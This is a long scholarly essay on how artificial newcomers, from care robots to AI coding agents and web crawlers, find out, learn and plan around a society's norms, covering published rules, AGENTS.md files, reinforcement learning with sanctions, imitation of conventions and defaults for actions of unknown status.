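The experiment does not establish that the notice changed anybody's behaviour. Matias could observe only the people who commented, so the notice may have attracted people who would have complied anyway. The notice also combined information with a threat, since it mentioned the penalty and the number of moderators. One result in the earlier analysis suggests that the information mattered. With the notice, compliance rose by 7.3 percentage points among newcomers but by only 2.2 points across all commenters, which would make sense if regular members already knew the rules. But regular members also had less room to improve.

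Matias cautions that other communities might see different results. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people who used a simulated news feed. Some messages reminded people of norms, while others appealed to their empathy or reputation. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. People saw them as they entered the platform, whereas Matias put specific grounds for removal at the top of each discussion. Concrete rules may work better than general reminders, and may work best when shown close to where people act, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

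The benefits of a new rule may also fade. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reports that adding a rule immediately improved a community's view of how it was governed, but that the effect diminished after six months. Matias's experiment was too short to detect a similar decline in compliance. The effect of his notice may be less likely to fade, since each newcomer sees the notice for the first time.

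### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers now write notices for AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, changing and running code. Many projects contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and explains which tools to use, how to run the tests and what style to follow. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, cite a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such files. Some of the instructions are norms. For example, an agent could install packages with a different tool, but the developers want it to use theirs.

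Gloaguen and colleagues gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. For tools specific to a project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

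Projects whose files mention a tool are probably also the ones where an agent most needs it, which may exaggerate the contrast. But the agents used project-specific tools more on the same tasks with a file than without one, so the instructions seem to have changed what they did.

The software around each model put the file into the model's context, the text the model works from, so these agents did not have to look for it. The experiment therefore tested whether agents follow instructions they have received, not whether they seek them out. One agent, GPT-5.1 Mini, still searched for the file and sometimes read it several times, although the contents were already in its context.

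The files made little difference to whether the agents completed their tasks. The developers' own files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the cost by about 19 per cent. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable change in correctness in 288 runs with two agents and 17 tasks. The agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, not because they lacked knowledge that a file could have supplied.

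Evidence on whether an AGENTS.md file improves agents' efficiency is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with the file finished about 20 per cent sooner on average and produced about 20 per cent less output. The reduction in output came mainly from a small number of runs with very high output.

Success rates are a poor measure of whether an agent follows norms. Gloaguen and colleagues, like Khatri, count a task as successful if the code passes a set of tests, and code can pass them while ignoring conventions that the developers care about. The figures on tool use come closer to measuring compliance, and they suggest that agents largely follow the file's instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that an agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. Many of the files contained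 overviews of the code, but these did not help the agents find the relevant parts sooner.

### Crawling rules on websites

Website owners have published norms for software for longer. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. By convention, it first reads a file on the site called robots.txt, in which the owner can ask crawlers to wait between requests, avoid certain pages or stay away altogether. The file does not stop a crawler that ignores it.

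*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that crawlers comply less as the rules become stricter. They were more likely to respect a request to slow down than a request to stay away. Search engine optimisation crawlers complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual crawlers varied widely. Publishing a rule lets operators know about it, but they may still reject it if it is too burdensome to follow.

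*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same study, adds that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt, which is surprising given their high compliance. Some of them may be satisfying rules they have not read. For example, a crawler that already fetches pages slowly complies with a request to slow down. Compliance alone therefore doesn't show that the published rule had any effect.

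Website owners now have to consider AI agents that visit for a user as well as crawlers that collect pages in bulk. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online merchants are for AI agents, cites data showing that crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. In the same data, robots.txt files excluded AI crawlers from entire sites more often than any other kind of visitor. The benchmark also cites a survey of newer permission files, such as llms.txt, across about four million domains.

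Some operators no longer rely on agents to read their terms and comply with them. By default, one large network blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new domains. Researchers have also proposed signed requests, which would help a site identify its visitors, and machine-readable terms with signed receipts. A receipt could later be evidence that an agent had obtained the terms, though not that it had understood them.

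### The work that remains for the newcomer

A society can publish only the norms that somebody has put into words. The staff of the care home may never have discussed how close a robot may pass to a sleeping resident, because no human colleague needed to be told. They may notice that they have such a norm only when the robot breaks it. Publication still saves work, because the staff can then add the norm to the list so that the next robot avoids the same mistake, but the first robot cannot assume that the list is complete.

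Written norms can also be too vague for a newcomer to apply. A person who reads that r/science does not allow off-topic comments still has to judge what counts as off-topic in a particular discussion. A rule for crawlers may leave it unclear whether an assistant may fetch a single page at its user's request. Whoever writes the norms could add definitions and examples, but more text can take more work to process. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used 20 per cent more reasoning tokens when it had the developers' file.

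The written rules may also differ from the enforced ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a review-checking program, one of its author's own systems, whose header did not match the number of active rules. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a description can become inaccurate even when it is in the same program as the rules. A newcomer that relies on an outdated description may avoid something harmless or, worse, do something that now brings a sanction.

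Padget's proposal would reduce this problem because the same policy model informs and monitors agents, so changing a rule in the model changes both the advice and the monitoring. The proposal would help less in a care home, where nurses enforce many of the norms by frowning rather than through a policy model.

Finally, publishing norms does not help an agent that never looks for them. A society can reduce this problem by putting the norms where newcomers will come across them. Matias posted them at the top of each discussion, and OperA's designers attach a contract to each role. The makers of the software that runs coding agents have largely solved the problem by agreeing on a file name and loading the file automatically. Crawlers also have an agreed place to look, but their operators have to program them to look there, and some apparently do not.

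After the society has published its norms, the newcomer, or whoever designs it, therefore still has to look for them, read them and work out how they apply to the newcomer's plans. This is much less work than watching strangers for sanctions and testing one candidate norm after another. For example, the care robot could check for house rules when it arrives, ask the staff where to find them if it sees none, and read them before planning its first route to the snack trolley.

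## The view that an agent can conform without representing norms

On this view, a society needs only the right behaviour from a newcomer. The residents of the care home want the robot to stay out of the snack queue, and they don't care whether it has a belief about queues. If the robot can learn the behaviour directly, by copying others or by trial and error, it doesn't need to find out what the norms are.

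An agent represents a norm, in this sense, when it stores the norm as a separate piece of information, such as a sentence or a rule, that it can consult when it plans. Alrawagfeh's newcomer does this when it adds a prohibition to its base. A neural network may not store norms this way, because training only adjusts the numbers that determine how it responds to what it observes.

Research on people gives the view some support. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children's early compliance and enforcement depend on mental processes that are not specific to norms. People tend to like what is familiar, and the behaviour that adults approve of is also more common. A child may therefore be unfriendly to somebody who breaks a norm simply because the behaviour is unexpected.

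### What an agent learns from a penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A designer can bring a norm into this process by subtracting a penalty for each sanction:

reward = task reward − λ × sanction

Here, the sanction is 1 if the agent has just been sanctioned and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. In NormGym, Li and colleagues give the newcomer 10 points for each of its two goals, and subtract 0.1 points for each step and 20 for each violation. One violation cancels the reward for both goals, so an agent that maximises its reward will take the longer route around the queue.

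Such an agent learns how many points it loses by taking the short route, which is not the same as learning that the route is prohibited. In NormGym, the staff punish every violation. If they punished only one in twenty, the average penalty would fall to 1 point, the same as the agent loses by taking ten steps, and the agent would learn to cut through the queue whenever that saved more than ten steps. A self-interested agent that knew the norm might make the same calculation, but its designer could tell it to comply regardless of the penalty.

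The approach needs no language for expressing rules and no separate step for identifying them. An agent can therefore learn norms that nobody has put into words, such as how close it may pass to a sleeping resident, as long as somebody reacts when it gets too close. Unlike Alrawagfeh's newcomer, it can also learn obligations. To learn to tip, it only has to discover that it gets more reward when it tips, without working out which missing event caused a penalty. But the designer still has to solve the problem of recognising sanctions, such as how to turn a nurse's frown into a number.

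### Copying a group's conventions

An agent that imitates a society's members can avoid violating norms while it learns. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, the agent learns to predict what members do in each situation and then does the same. It will also copy habits that are not norms, which is usually harmless. Copying an agent with a different role can cause more trouble. For example, a robot that imitated the residents would take a chair along the wall and lengthen the queue.

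Cloning usually needs many examples. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, reduced the number by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They considered an agent that trains in a simulation before joining a real group. Such agents often train by self-play, in which several agents learn by interacting. The agents may settle on a convention that works among themselves, such as driving on the left, and then join a group that drives on the right.

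The remedy is to add a small set D of observations from the real group, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that a member took in it. During self-play, each agent learns to increase the sum

expected reward + w × Σ<sub>(s,a)∈D</sub> log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and w is the weight given to imitation. The second term grows as the agent becomes more likely to do what the members did.

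Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the combined method in a traffic game with ten agents on a grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for colliding with another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play alone produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent trained under one did badly among agents that followed the other. With only 20 observations, two for each agent, the combined method reliably led to the group's convention. Cloning from the same observations did not produce a competent driver. The combined method needed so few observations because the agents learned to drive from 800,000 simulated episodes, and the observations only had to determine which side of the road they used.

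In a second game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. This allowed 6,840 codes (20 × 19 × 18). Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only had to match landmarks with symbols, but it failed for the listener, which also had to navigate. The combined method worked for both.

In the last game, two agents could collect plants for 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play alone never led to joint hunting, because hunting isn't worthwhile until the partner hunts too. When the agent also had a moderate number of observations of hunters, it often learned to hunt. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up, explains that the observations widen the range of starting points from which self-play reaches the desired convention.

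These results apply to groups with a stable convention that no member gains by breaking. The snack queue is different, because a robot that cuts through it reaches the trolley sooner. The agents also learned conventions rather than norms, as did the drivers in Savarimuthu's simulation.

### Learning to punish and comply

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies reinforcement learning with sanctions. Eight agents at a time collect berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible.

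Some of the populations had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could punish another by firing a beam at it. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The agents had no built-in concept of a rule, yet they learned to enforce the taboo and then to comply with it. They first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then became better at punishing those that had broken the taboo, and finally ate fewer of the forbidden berries. Populations without the taboo never learned to avoid the poison. It is easier to connect eating a berry with an immediate punishment than with a delayed illness, so the taboo protected agents that had not learned what the poison did.

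Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. Populations with both taboos ate more forbidden berries early in training but fewer later on, even though they had two colours to avoid. They also ate less poison. The researchers attribute this to the extra taboo giving agents more practice at punishing and more experience of punishment. In the 2020 version of the paper, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The abstract of the 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, claims more broadly that the second taboo improved overall returns.

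The game made this easier than it would be in a care home, because it determined which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removed the fixed taboos. Its agents could zap one another with a beam. Whenever one agent had the chance to zap another, every agent received a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a separate network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees another doing. The agent earned a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and lost twice as much for zapping when it did not.

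In one of the two test games, agents planted berries, which grew faster the more of the field was a single colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, the group had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, groups with classifiers were better at settling on one option than groups without them, and earned more even after losses from being punished. But some groups in the planting game settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because the classifiers amplified whatever pattern of punishment happened to appear early, whether or not it served the group.

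Vinitsky and colleagues' agent falls between this view and the view that a newcomer must identify norms. Its classifier is a separate record of what the group punishes, which the agent uses when deciding whether to zap. But the record consists of numbers in a network, so neither the agent nor anyone else can read a rule from it.

The design also shares a problem with norm identification. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after a fixed period, because when they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible explanation they suggest is that the classifier lost the ability to classify behaviour that no longer occurred. Alrawagfeh makes the same complaint about agents that delete a norm when they stop seeing violations. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but it then cannot learn that the group has begun to disapprove of something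 else.

In both sets of experiments, all the agents learned together from scratch. The results show that a population can come to enforce and obey norms without stating them, but this is only indirect evidence about a newcomer to an established society.

### Objections and replies

Opponents object that an agent that learns by trial and error must break a norm, probably many times, before it learns to comply. Public sanctions only partly solve this problem. In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, the agent learns whom to punish from other agents' sanctions, but it learns to comply mainly by being punished itself.

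*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that assume a society's members share a set of rules, and that infer those rules from the members' behaviour. The paper reports that these agents need "orders of magnitude less experience" than agents that learn from sanctions by reinforcement. But the rule-learners had an advantage in this comparison, because they started with a set of possible rules and a fairly accurate model of their surroundings.

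Those who favour reinforcement learning can reply that the agent should make its mistakes in a simulation, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers did. That works well for collisions, which are easy to simulate. To simulate a care home, the designer would also have to program how residents and staff react to a robot in the queue, so the designer would already need to know many of the norms.

Opponents also expect learned behaviour to fail when the surroundings change. Li and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps on each norm, and the better of two designs completed its task without a violation in 12.7 per cent of tests in a familiar room but only 2.0 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Agents trained without penalties also reached far fewer goals in the unfamiliar rooms, so the drop was partly due to poor navigation. If the norm changes instead, an agent that has learned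 to avoid the short route has no opportunity to discover that the staff now allow it, because it no longer goes that way.

The main reply is that these agents had too little prior training. An agent trained in many different societies might learn how conventions usually vary, and then need only a few observations to adjust to a new one. The traffic game makes this plausible, since 20 observations were enough there. But those agents had the observations throughout their training, so their results do not show that a trained agent can switch conventions quickly. The pretrained language models that Li and colleagues tested generalised better to unfamiliar rooms. However, those models wrote down an estimate of the norm and used it in the tests, so their results do not show what prior training can do without a written norm.

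Prior training can also teach an agent outdated norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training on children's stories, which may reflect parenting norms from ten or twenty years ago that have since gone out of fashion.

A further objection is that an agent without a stated norm cannot explain or question what it does. If a nurse asks the robot why it went round by the corridor, it has no rule to cite. This matters most when there is a case for an exception, such as when a resident falls on the far side of the queue. A robot that knows the norm can consider whether it applies in an emergency, or ask, whereas one that has only learned to avoid a penalty may take the long way round because its training included no emergencies.

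Köster and colleagues give an example that supports this view. Some Latin American groups traditionally add a handful of ash when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb the vitamin niacin and so helps prevent a serious disease. The cooks generally cannot explain the practice except as a tradition, but they still benefit from it. However, they can tell a newcomer to add ash, which an agent that has only learned the behaviour cannot do.

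The same limitation affects enforcement. Agents in both sets of experiments punished others without stating a norm, so they could enforce one in a basic sense. But an agent that cannot state the norm cannot explain its penalties, and an unexplained penalty may leave the offender unsure what it did wrong. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment, messages and both together in a game where people can contribute to a common good. It reports that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a signal about the norm.

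### Whether the behaviour carries over

Moving a trained agent to different surroundings while keeping the norm the same would help to test this view against the view that a newcomer must find out the norms, but none of the experiments by Lerer and Peysakhovich, Köster and colleagues, or Vinitsky and colleagues did this. Suppose the care home moves the snack trolley to another room, where the residents queue along a different wall. A robot that has identified the norm against crossing the queue should go round the new queue on its first trip, provided it recognises the queue. A robot that has only learned to avoid one part of the old room will cut through the new queue until somebody sanctions it again.

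If an agent can do without a stated norm, then after training in enough different rooms it should avoid the new queue as promptly as an agent that has one. A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same prior training and the same experience of the home, then count their violations in a room that neither has seen.

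## What a plan may assume about an action of unknown status

A newcomer usually has to act before it has learned all of a society's norms. The care robot may have read the house rules and watched the staff for an hour and still not know whether it is allowed to take the short route across the common room. Its planner can assume that the route is allowed, assume that it is forbidden, or leave the question open and account for the risk.

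### The sealing principle

Most research on planning with norms assumes that an action of unknown status is permitted. It relies on the sealing principle, which Alrawagfeh takes from a 1997 paper by Royakkers: "whatever is not prohibited is permitted". The principle keeps planning simple because the agent has to store only prohibitions and obligations, not permissions.

The principle is sound only for an agent that knows all the prohibitions. Such an agent can conclude that any action missing from its list is permitted, but a newcomer with a partial list can conclude only that it knows of no prohibition on the action. Alrawagfeh expects newcomers to have partial lists even after they have tried to identify the norms, because their methods miss some norms and because norms change.

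Philosophers distinguish weak from strong permission. An action is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it, and strongly permitted if a norm expressly allows it. Flying a kite in a park is weakly permitted if the park has no rule about kites, and strongly permitted if a sign at the gate allows it. A newcomer can confirm the strong permission by reading the sign, but it would have to know every rule in the park to be sure of the weak one.

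Alrawagfeh's punishment-based definition of permission is close to weak permission. But his newcomer learns permissions from positive evidence, so it does not need to know all the prohibitions first.

### Gaps in the norms and gaps in knowledge

Sometimes an agent cannot find out an action's status because the society has not settled it. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin called this a normative gap in their 1971 book *Normative Systems*. Rodríguez summarizes a normative gap as a case for which a system of norms provides no solution. For example, the care home's staff may have no norm about whether a robot may join a resident's birthday party because they have never considered it.

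Alchourrón and Bulygin also described gaps that arise in applying an existing norm to a particular case. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) explains that a gap of knowledge comes from ignorance of the facts of the case, and a gap of recognition from vague concepts. Suppose the robot knows that it may not cross the snack queue, and sees a woman sitting on the last chair along the wall. If it does not know whether she is waiting for a snack, it has a gap of knowledge. If it knows that she sat down to wait for a snack and has since fallen asleep, it may still have a gap of recognition, because it may be unclear whether she counts as queuing.

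A newcomer that has never heard of the rule about the queue is in a different position from all of these, because the rule exists, it clearly covers the case, and everyone else in the room knows it. A society can close its normative gaps by adopting a general rule that permits whatever the society does not prohibit, but this doesn't help a newcomer that does not know what the society prohibits.

The robot can fill gaps in its knowledge by asking a resident or a member of staff. But if it asks whether it may come to the birthday party, the staff will have to decide, because there is no existing answer to report.

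Alrawagfeh's planner classifies actions as prohibited, obligatory, permitted or unknown. The unknown category describes the agent's knowledge rather than the society's norms, so an action leaves it as soon as the agent learns the action's status. This category lets a planner prefer an action it knows to be permitted over one whose status is unknown. The sealing principle rules out that preference because it treats both actions as permitted.

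### Predicting the sanctions of a plan

Planners differ in how they treat even a known prohibition. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* describes an earlier method that suppresses any plan that would violate one. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues find this too blunt. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, they restrict how the agent may carry out the plan instead. In their flood scenario, a prohibition on evacuating people to unsafe areas leaves the evacuation plan available but limits where people can be taken. Their agent can also violate a norm when it could not otherwise reach its goal, or when violation leads to an outcome with a higher utility score.

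Alrawagfeh's planner compares plans by their utility too, so it has to predict which sanctions each plan would bring. It does so with the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in the 1980s. A fact that can change over time, such as whether a robot is holding a key, is called a fluent. The agent has a record of which actions happen at which times, and rules for which fluents each action starts or ends. From these it works out what is true at a given moment:

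holdsAt(F, t<sub>2</sub>) ← happens(A, t<sub>1</sub>) ∧ initiates(A, F, t<sub>1</sub>) ∧ t<sub>1</sub> < t<sub>2</sub> ∧ ¬clipped(t<sub>1</sub>, F, t<sub>2</sub>)

In words, fluent F holds at time t<sub>2</sub> if an earlier action A started it and nothing has ended it ("clipped" it) since. A robot that picked up a key at noon still has it at one o'clock unless it put the key down in between.

In the standard version, a fluent starts immediately after the action. Alrawagfeh adds a separate starting time because some actions have delayed effects. His example is a ban on using phones on a plane that applies once passengers have stowed their bags and sat down, rather than when they board.

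He represents norms with fluents for punishments and rewards. Violating a prohibition or an obligation starts a punishment of a given size, and fulfilling an obligation may start a reward. Using a permission starts a fluent with the value 1, which the planner uses only for counting.

To evaluate a plan, the agent makes a temporary copy of its beliefs and adds the plan's actions as if it had already performed them. It then works out which punishments and rewards would follow, and calculates

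U(plan) = value of the goal + rewards − sanctions.

The agent discards any plan whose utility is zero or less and keeps the plan with the highest utility. If several plans tie, it picks the one that uses the most known permissions, which Alrawagfeh calls the safest plan.

The calculation can also include the agent's earlier actions. If drivers lose their licence for running a third red light, a plan to run one red light looks harmless to an agent that has forgotten it already ran two.

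### The mining experiments

Alrawagfeh tested the safest-plan rule in a simulated mining society, where two agents competed to collect ten pieces of gold and ten of silver. Both valued a successful collection of gold at 10 points, and both knew of an obligation to collect silver after gold, which brought a reward of 10. A third agent monitored them and issued sanctions, including one of 15 for dropping silver in the gold depot, which neither competitor knew was prohibited.

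Two of the five available plans tied for the highest predicted utility. In both, the agent took gold to the gold depot and then collected silver, but the plans differed in where it took the silver.

| | Silver to the silver depot | Silver to the gold depot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal | 10 | 10 |
| Reward for collecting silver | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted utility | 20 | 20 |
| Sanction unknown to the agents | 0 | 15 |
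| Actual utility | 20 | 5 |
| Known permissions used | 2 | 1 |

One agent chose between these plans at random, which gives an average of 12.5 points. The other also knew that it was permitted to drop gold in the gold depot and silver in the silver depot. It therefore took the plan that used both permissions and received 20 points each time.

Over ten runs, the safer agent averaged higher utility than its competitor and received exactly the utility it had predicted. It collected less ore, because it spent longer choosing its plans while its competitor was already mining. By the figures in the table, it could complete only five plans for every eight of its competitor's and still match its competitor's utility (5 × 20 = 8 × 12.5).

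Slow reasoning could matter more when an agent's competitors are faster. In an earlier experiment, Alrawagfeh compared two agents while three others picked up whatever they found, and the two collected only 11 of the 40 pieces between them. He leaves the running time of his method to future work.

### Weaknesses of the safest-plan rule

The experiment gave the safer agent the permission it needed, which was that silver may go in the silver depot. Without it, both plans would have used one known permission, and the safer agent would have had to choose at random too. The result shows that a relevant permission can help, but not how often a newcomer will have one.

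The rule also uses permissions only to break ties between plans. Suppose dropping silver in the gold depot saved a little time, so that the plan had an expected value of 21 points instead of 20. The agent would choose it without counting permissions, incur the sanction of 15, and end up with 6 points. Exact ties are common when plans have round-number values, as in this simulation, but would be rare if the agent also considered distance, time and battery use.

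Counting permissions also favours long plans. Suppose the care robot can deliver a snack in two steps, both known to be permitted. Another plan of equal utility takes six steps, of which four are known to be permitted and two are unknown. Alrawagfeh's rule selects the longer plan, by four permissions to two, although the shorter one has no unknown steps. Choosing the plan with the fewest unknown steps would be better, but it would still treat all unknown steps as equally risky, whether the robot would be moving a chair or opening a resident's medicine cabinet.

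*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, treats permissions only as exceptions to obligations and prohibitions. In its example, an agent that has to build a refugee camp within a certain area may get permission to build it further away, but loses some of the society's trust if it uses that permission. Such an agent has a reason to avoid using permissions, whereas Alrawagfeh's seeks them out. The two approaches are compatible, because Oren and colleagues' agent needs a permission to excuse what would otherwise be a violation, while Alrawagfeh's uses permissions as evidence that a plan is safe.

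### Weighing the chance of a sanction

A planner can avoid these problems by including the risk in each plan's utility. If an action has a probability p of bringing a sanction of size s, the plan's expected utility is

U − p × s.

In the mining example, the plan that earns 21 points if there is no sanction has an expected value of 21 − 15p. When p is greater than 1/15, or about 7 per cent, this is less than the 20 points from the plan known to be safe, so the agent should take the safe plan. Long plans gain no advantage, because steps known to be permitted add nothing to the total and each step of unknown status subtracts its expected sanction.

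Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build a similar calculation into the reward of their rule-learning agents. They subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation, weighted by the agent's current belief that the norm exists. The penalty represents the agent's own motivation to comply, so it applies whether or not anyone sees the violation.

In practice, these agents use one of two simpler methods, because n possible norms can form 2<sup>n</sup> sets and planning for all of them is difficult. With thresholding, the agent complies with every norm whose probability is above a chosen level. With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, complies with that set for a while, and then draws again. A robot that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that crossing the room is prohibited would avoid crossing in about 30 per cent of these periods.

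Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest thresholding where violations are serious enough, and sampling where the agent needs to explore. Sampling helps an agent discover that a suspected norm does not exist, but the agent will sometimes break a real one. Using a single threshold for all norms does not account for how much each norm matters. With a threshold of 50 per cent, an agent would obey a trivial norm that it thinks 60 per cent likely and ignore a vital one that it thinks 40 per cent likely.

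The main difficulty with expected utility is getting the numbers. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which weighs norms against each other by how serious it is to violate them, requires somebody to specify the norms and their weights in advance. A newcomer that does not know whether a prohibition exists will often not know how large the sanction would be either. Alrawagfeh's rule requires no such estimates, but an agent that uses expected utility may not need precise ones. In the example above, it only has to judge whether the chance of a sanction is above or below 7 per cent.

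### Treating the unknown as forbidden

An agent that cannot estimate the risk may do better to assume that any action of unknown status is forbidden. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, call this assumption Prohibitive Closure. They call the opposite assumption, that such an action is permitted, Permissive Closure. They recommend Prohibitive Closure for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and Permissive Closure for simple acts, such as walking or sitting.

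The agent SocialBot learns norms from what people tell it, and carries out a plan only if it can prove that the plan is permissible. In one example, Karli says that SocialBot may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. Under Prohibitive Closure, it may then do so but may not share any of her other medical information.

Even under Prohibitive Closure, an agent should record unknown actions separately from prohibited ones. If Karli says, "You may share my medical records," SocialBot may then tell her husband about her prescriptions, unless she has already specifically prohibited telling him. An agent that stored both unknown and prohibited actions as "forbidden" could not tell which ones the general permission should change.

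Prohibitive Closure can prevent an agent from doing anything useful. Alrawagfeh's safer miner had stated permission to drop each metal in its own depot, but none to move around or pick up gold. If it had treated both as forbidden, it would have collected nothing. A robot with this default therefore needs either a long list of permissions before it starts work or a separate, permissive default for ordinary actions. Somebody then has to decide which actions are ordinary, and even crossing a room may break a norm if people are queuing there.

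An action of unknown status may also be obligatory. If a resident falls and the robot does not know whether it may leave its station to help, under Prohibitive Closure it stays where it is, even though the staff may expect any nearby robot to respond. SocialBot's design does not solve this problem, because an obligation only permits the robot to act on a plan it is already considering.

A society can also adopt either default as one of its own rules. Alrawagfeh mentions a 2005 system by Alexander Artikis and others that prohibits any action that is not permitted, and a 2009 system by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti that permits any action that is neither prohibited nor obligatory. A newcomer that knows it is in the first system can safely treat any action it doesn't know to be permitted as forbidden, although it may miss some opportunities. In the second system, an action of unknown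 status may still be unsafe, because the newcomer may not know all the prohibitions.

### When the agent does not know how strict enforcement is

An agent that knows an action is prohibited may still not know how likely a sanction is. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, study this using a normative Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each state. Solving it gives a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. The normative version adds a set of norms with penalties and, for each norm n, the probability D(n) that the organisation in charge detects a violation.

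Their example is a grid of 25 cells with a no-parking cell in the middle. An agent that stops there gains 0.5 points if nobody detects it and loses 1 point if somebody does. At a detection rate of D, stopping is therefore worth

0.5 × (1 − D) − 1 × D = 0.5 − 1.5D,

which is positive only if D is below one third.

Meneguzzi and colleagues had agents learn policies for detection rates ranging from 0 to 1, then put them all in a world where the rate was 0.5. Agents that had learned to expect weaker enforcement received less than they expected, because they incurred more sanctions. Those that had learned to expect stricter enforcement received what they expected, so they had no sign that they were wrong.

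The paper suggests that these cautious agents could have earned more by parking illegally. Its figures do not support this, since stopping in the cell loses 0.25 points on average when the detection rate is 0.5. Parking illegally would have earned them more only if the true rate had been below about one third.

An organisation can take advantage of uncorrected overestimates. Meneguzzi and colleagues propose that it watch newcomers closely, then reduce the monitoring once they have learned to comply. The care home's staff could correct the robot every time in its first week and then largely stop checking. The robot would keep complying as long as it did not revise its estimate.

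The same asymmetry affects the choice of a default for unknown actions. An agent that wrongly assumes an action is permitted will discover its mistake when somebody punishes it for the action. An agent that wrongly assumes the action is forbidden never tries it, so it has to learn from other agents or from what people tell it.

Li and colleagues model the opposite kind of ignorance in NormGym, using a mixed-observability Markov decision process in which the newcomer can see everything in its surroundings except the norm. Every violation brings a sanction, so the newcomer only has to work out what the norm is. Many newcomers will be unsure both what the norm is and whether anyone will enforce it. If the care robot thinks it 60 per cent likely that crossing the room is prohibited, and 50 per cent likely that anyone would sanction a violation, the chance of a sanction is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per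 cent.

### When the agent does not know the institutional facts

An agent that does not know an institutional fact may not realise that an action's status is unknown. If the care robot knows the rule about the queue but not that the seated residents are queuing, its beliefs lack the condition for punishment, so it predicts no sanction when it simulates the short route. If it also knows that walking across an empty floor is permitted, it may even count the route as the safest plan.

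Adding norms to the robot's list doesn't solve this, because the list already includes the right one. The robot would have to treat the facts in the norm's conditions as uncertain too. For example, it could estimate the probability that a row of people facing a snack trolley is a queue, and use that as the chance of a sanction.

Ignorance of institutional power affects a plan in another way. If the robot is unsure whether it is a registered buyer, its order for gloves may bring no sanction and still fail. If the gloves are worth G points and the chance that the order is invalid is q, the order is worth

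(1 − q) × G

before any costs. The robot would overestimate its value if it looked only for prohibitions. A planner should therefore check separately whether an action is permitted and whether it will count.

An invalid action is often easier to check for afterwards than a forbidden one. The robot can ask the supplier to confirm the order and, if it was invalid, have a member of staff place it again. The loss is then mostly time, provided the robot checks before the home runs out of gloves. Checking afterwards is less useful when the action was forbidden, because the robot cannot undo pushing through a queue.

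### Acting, waiting or asking

So far, the agent has had to choose a plan using only what it already knows. It could also wait and watch, or ask somebody. Acting at once risks punishment, but waiting loses time. Alrawagfeh's newcomer eases this dilemma by learning some permissions early. But if a plan of unknown status could achieve more than the safe one, the newcomer still has to decide whether that plan's status is worth finding out.

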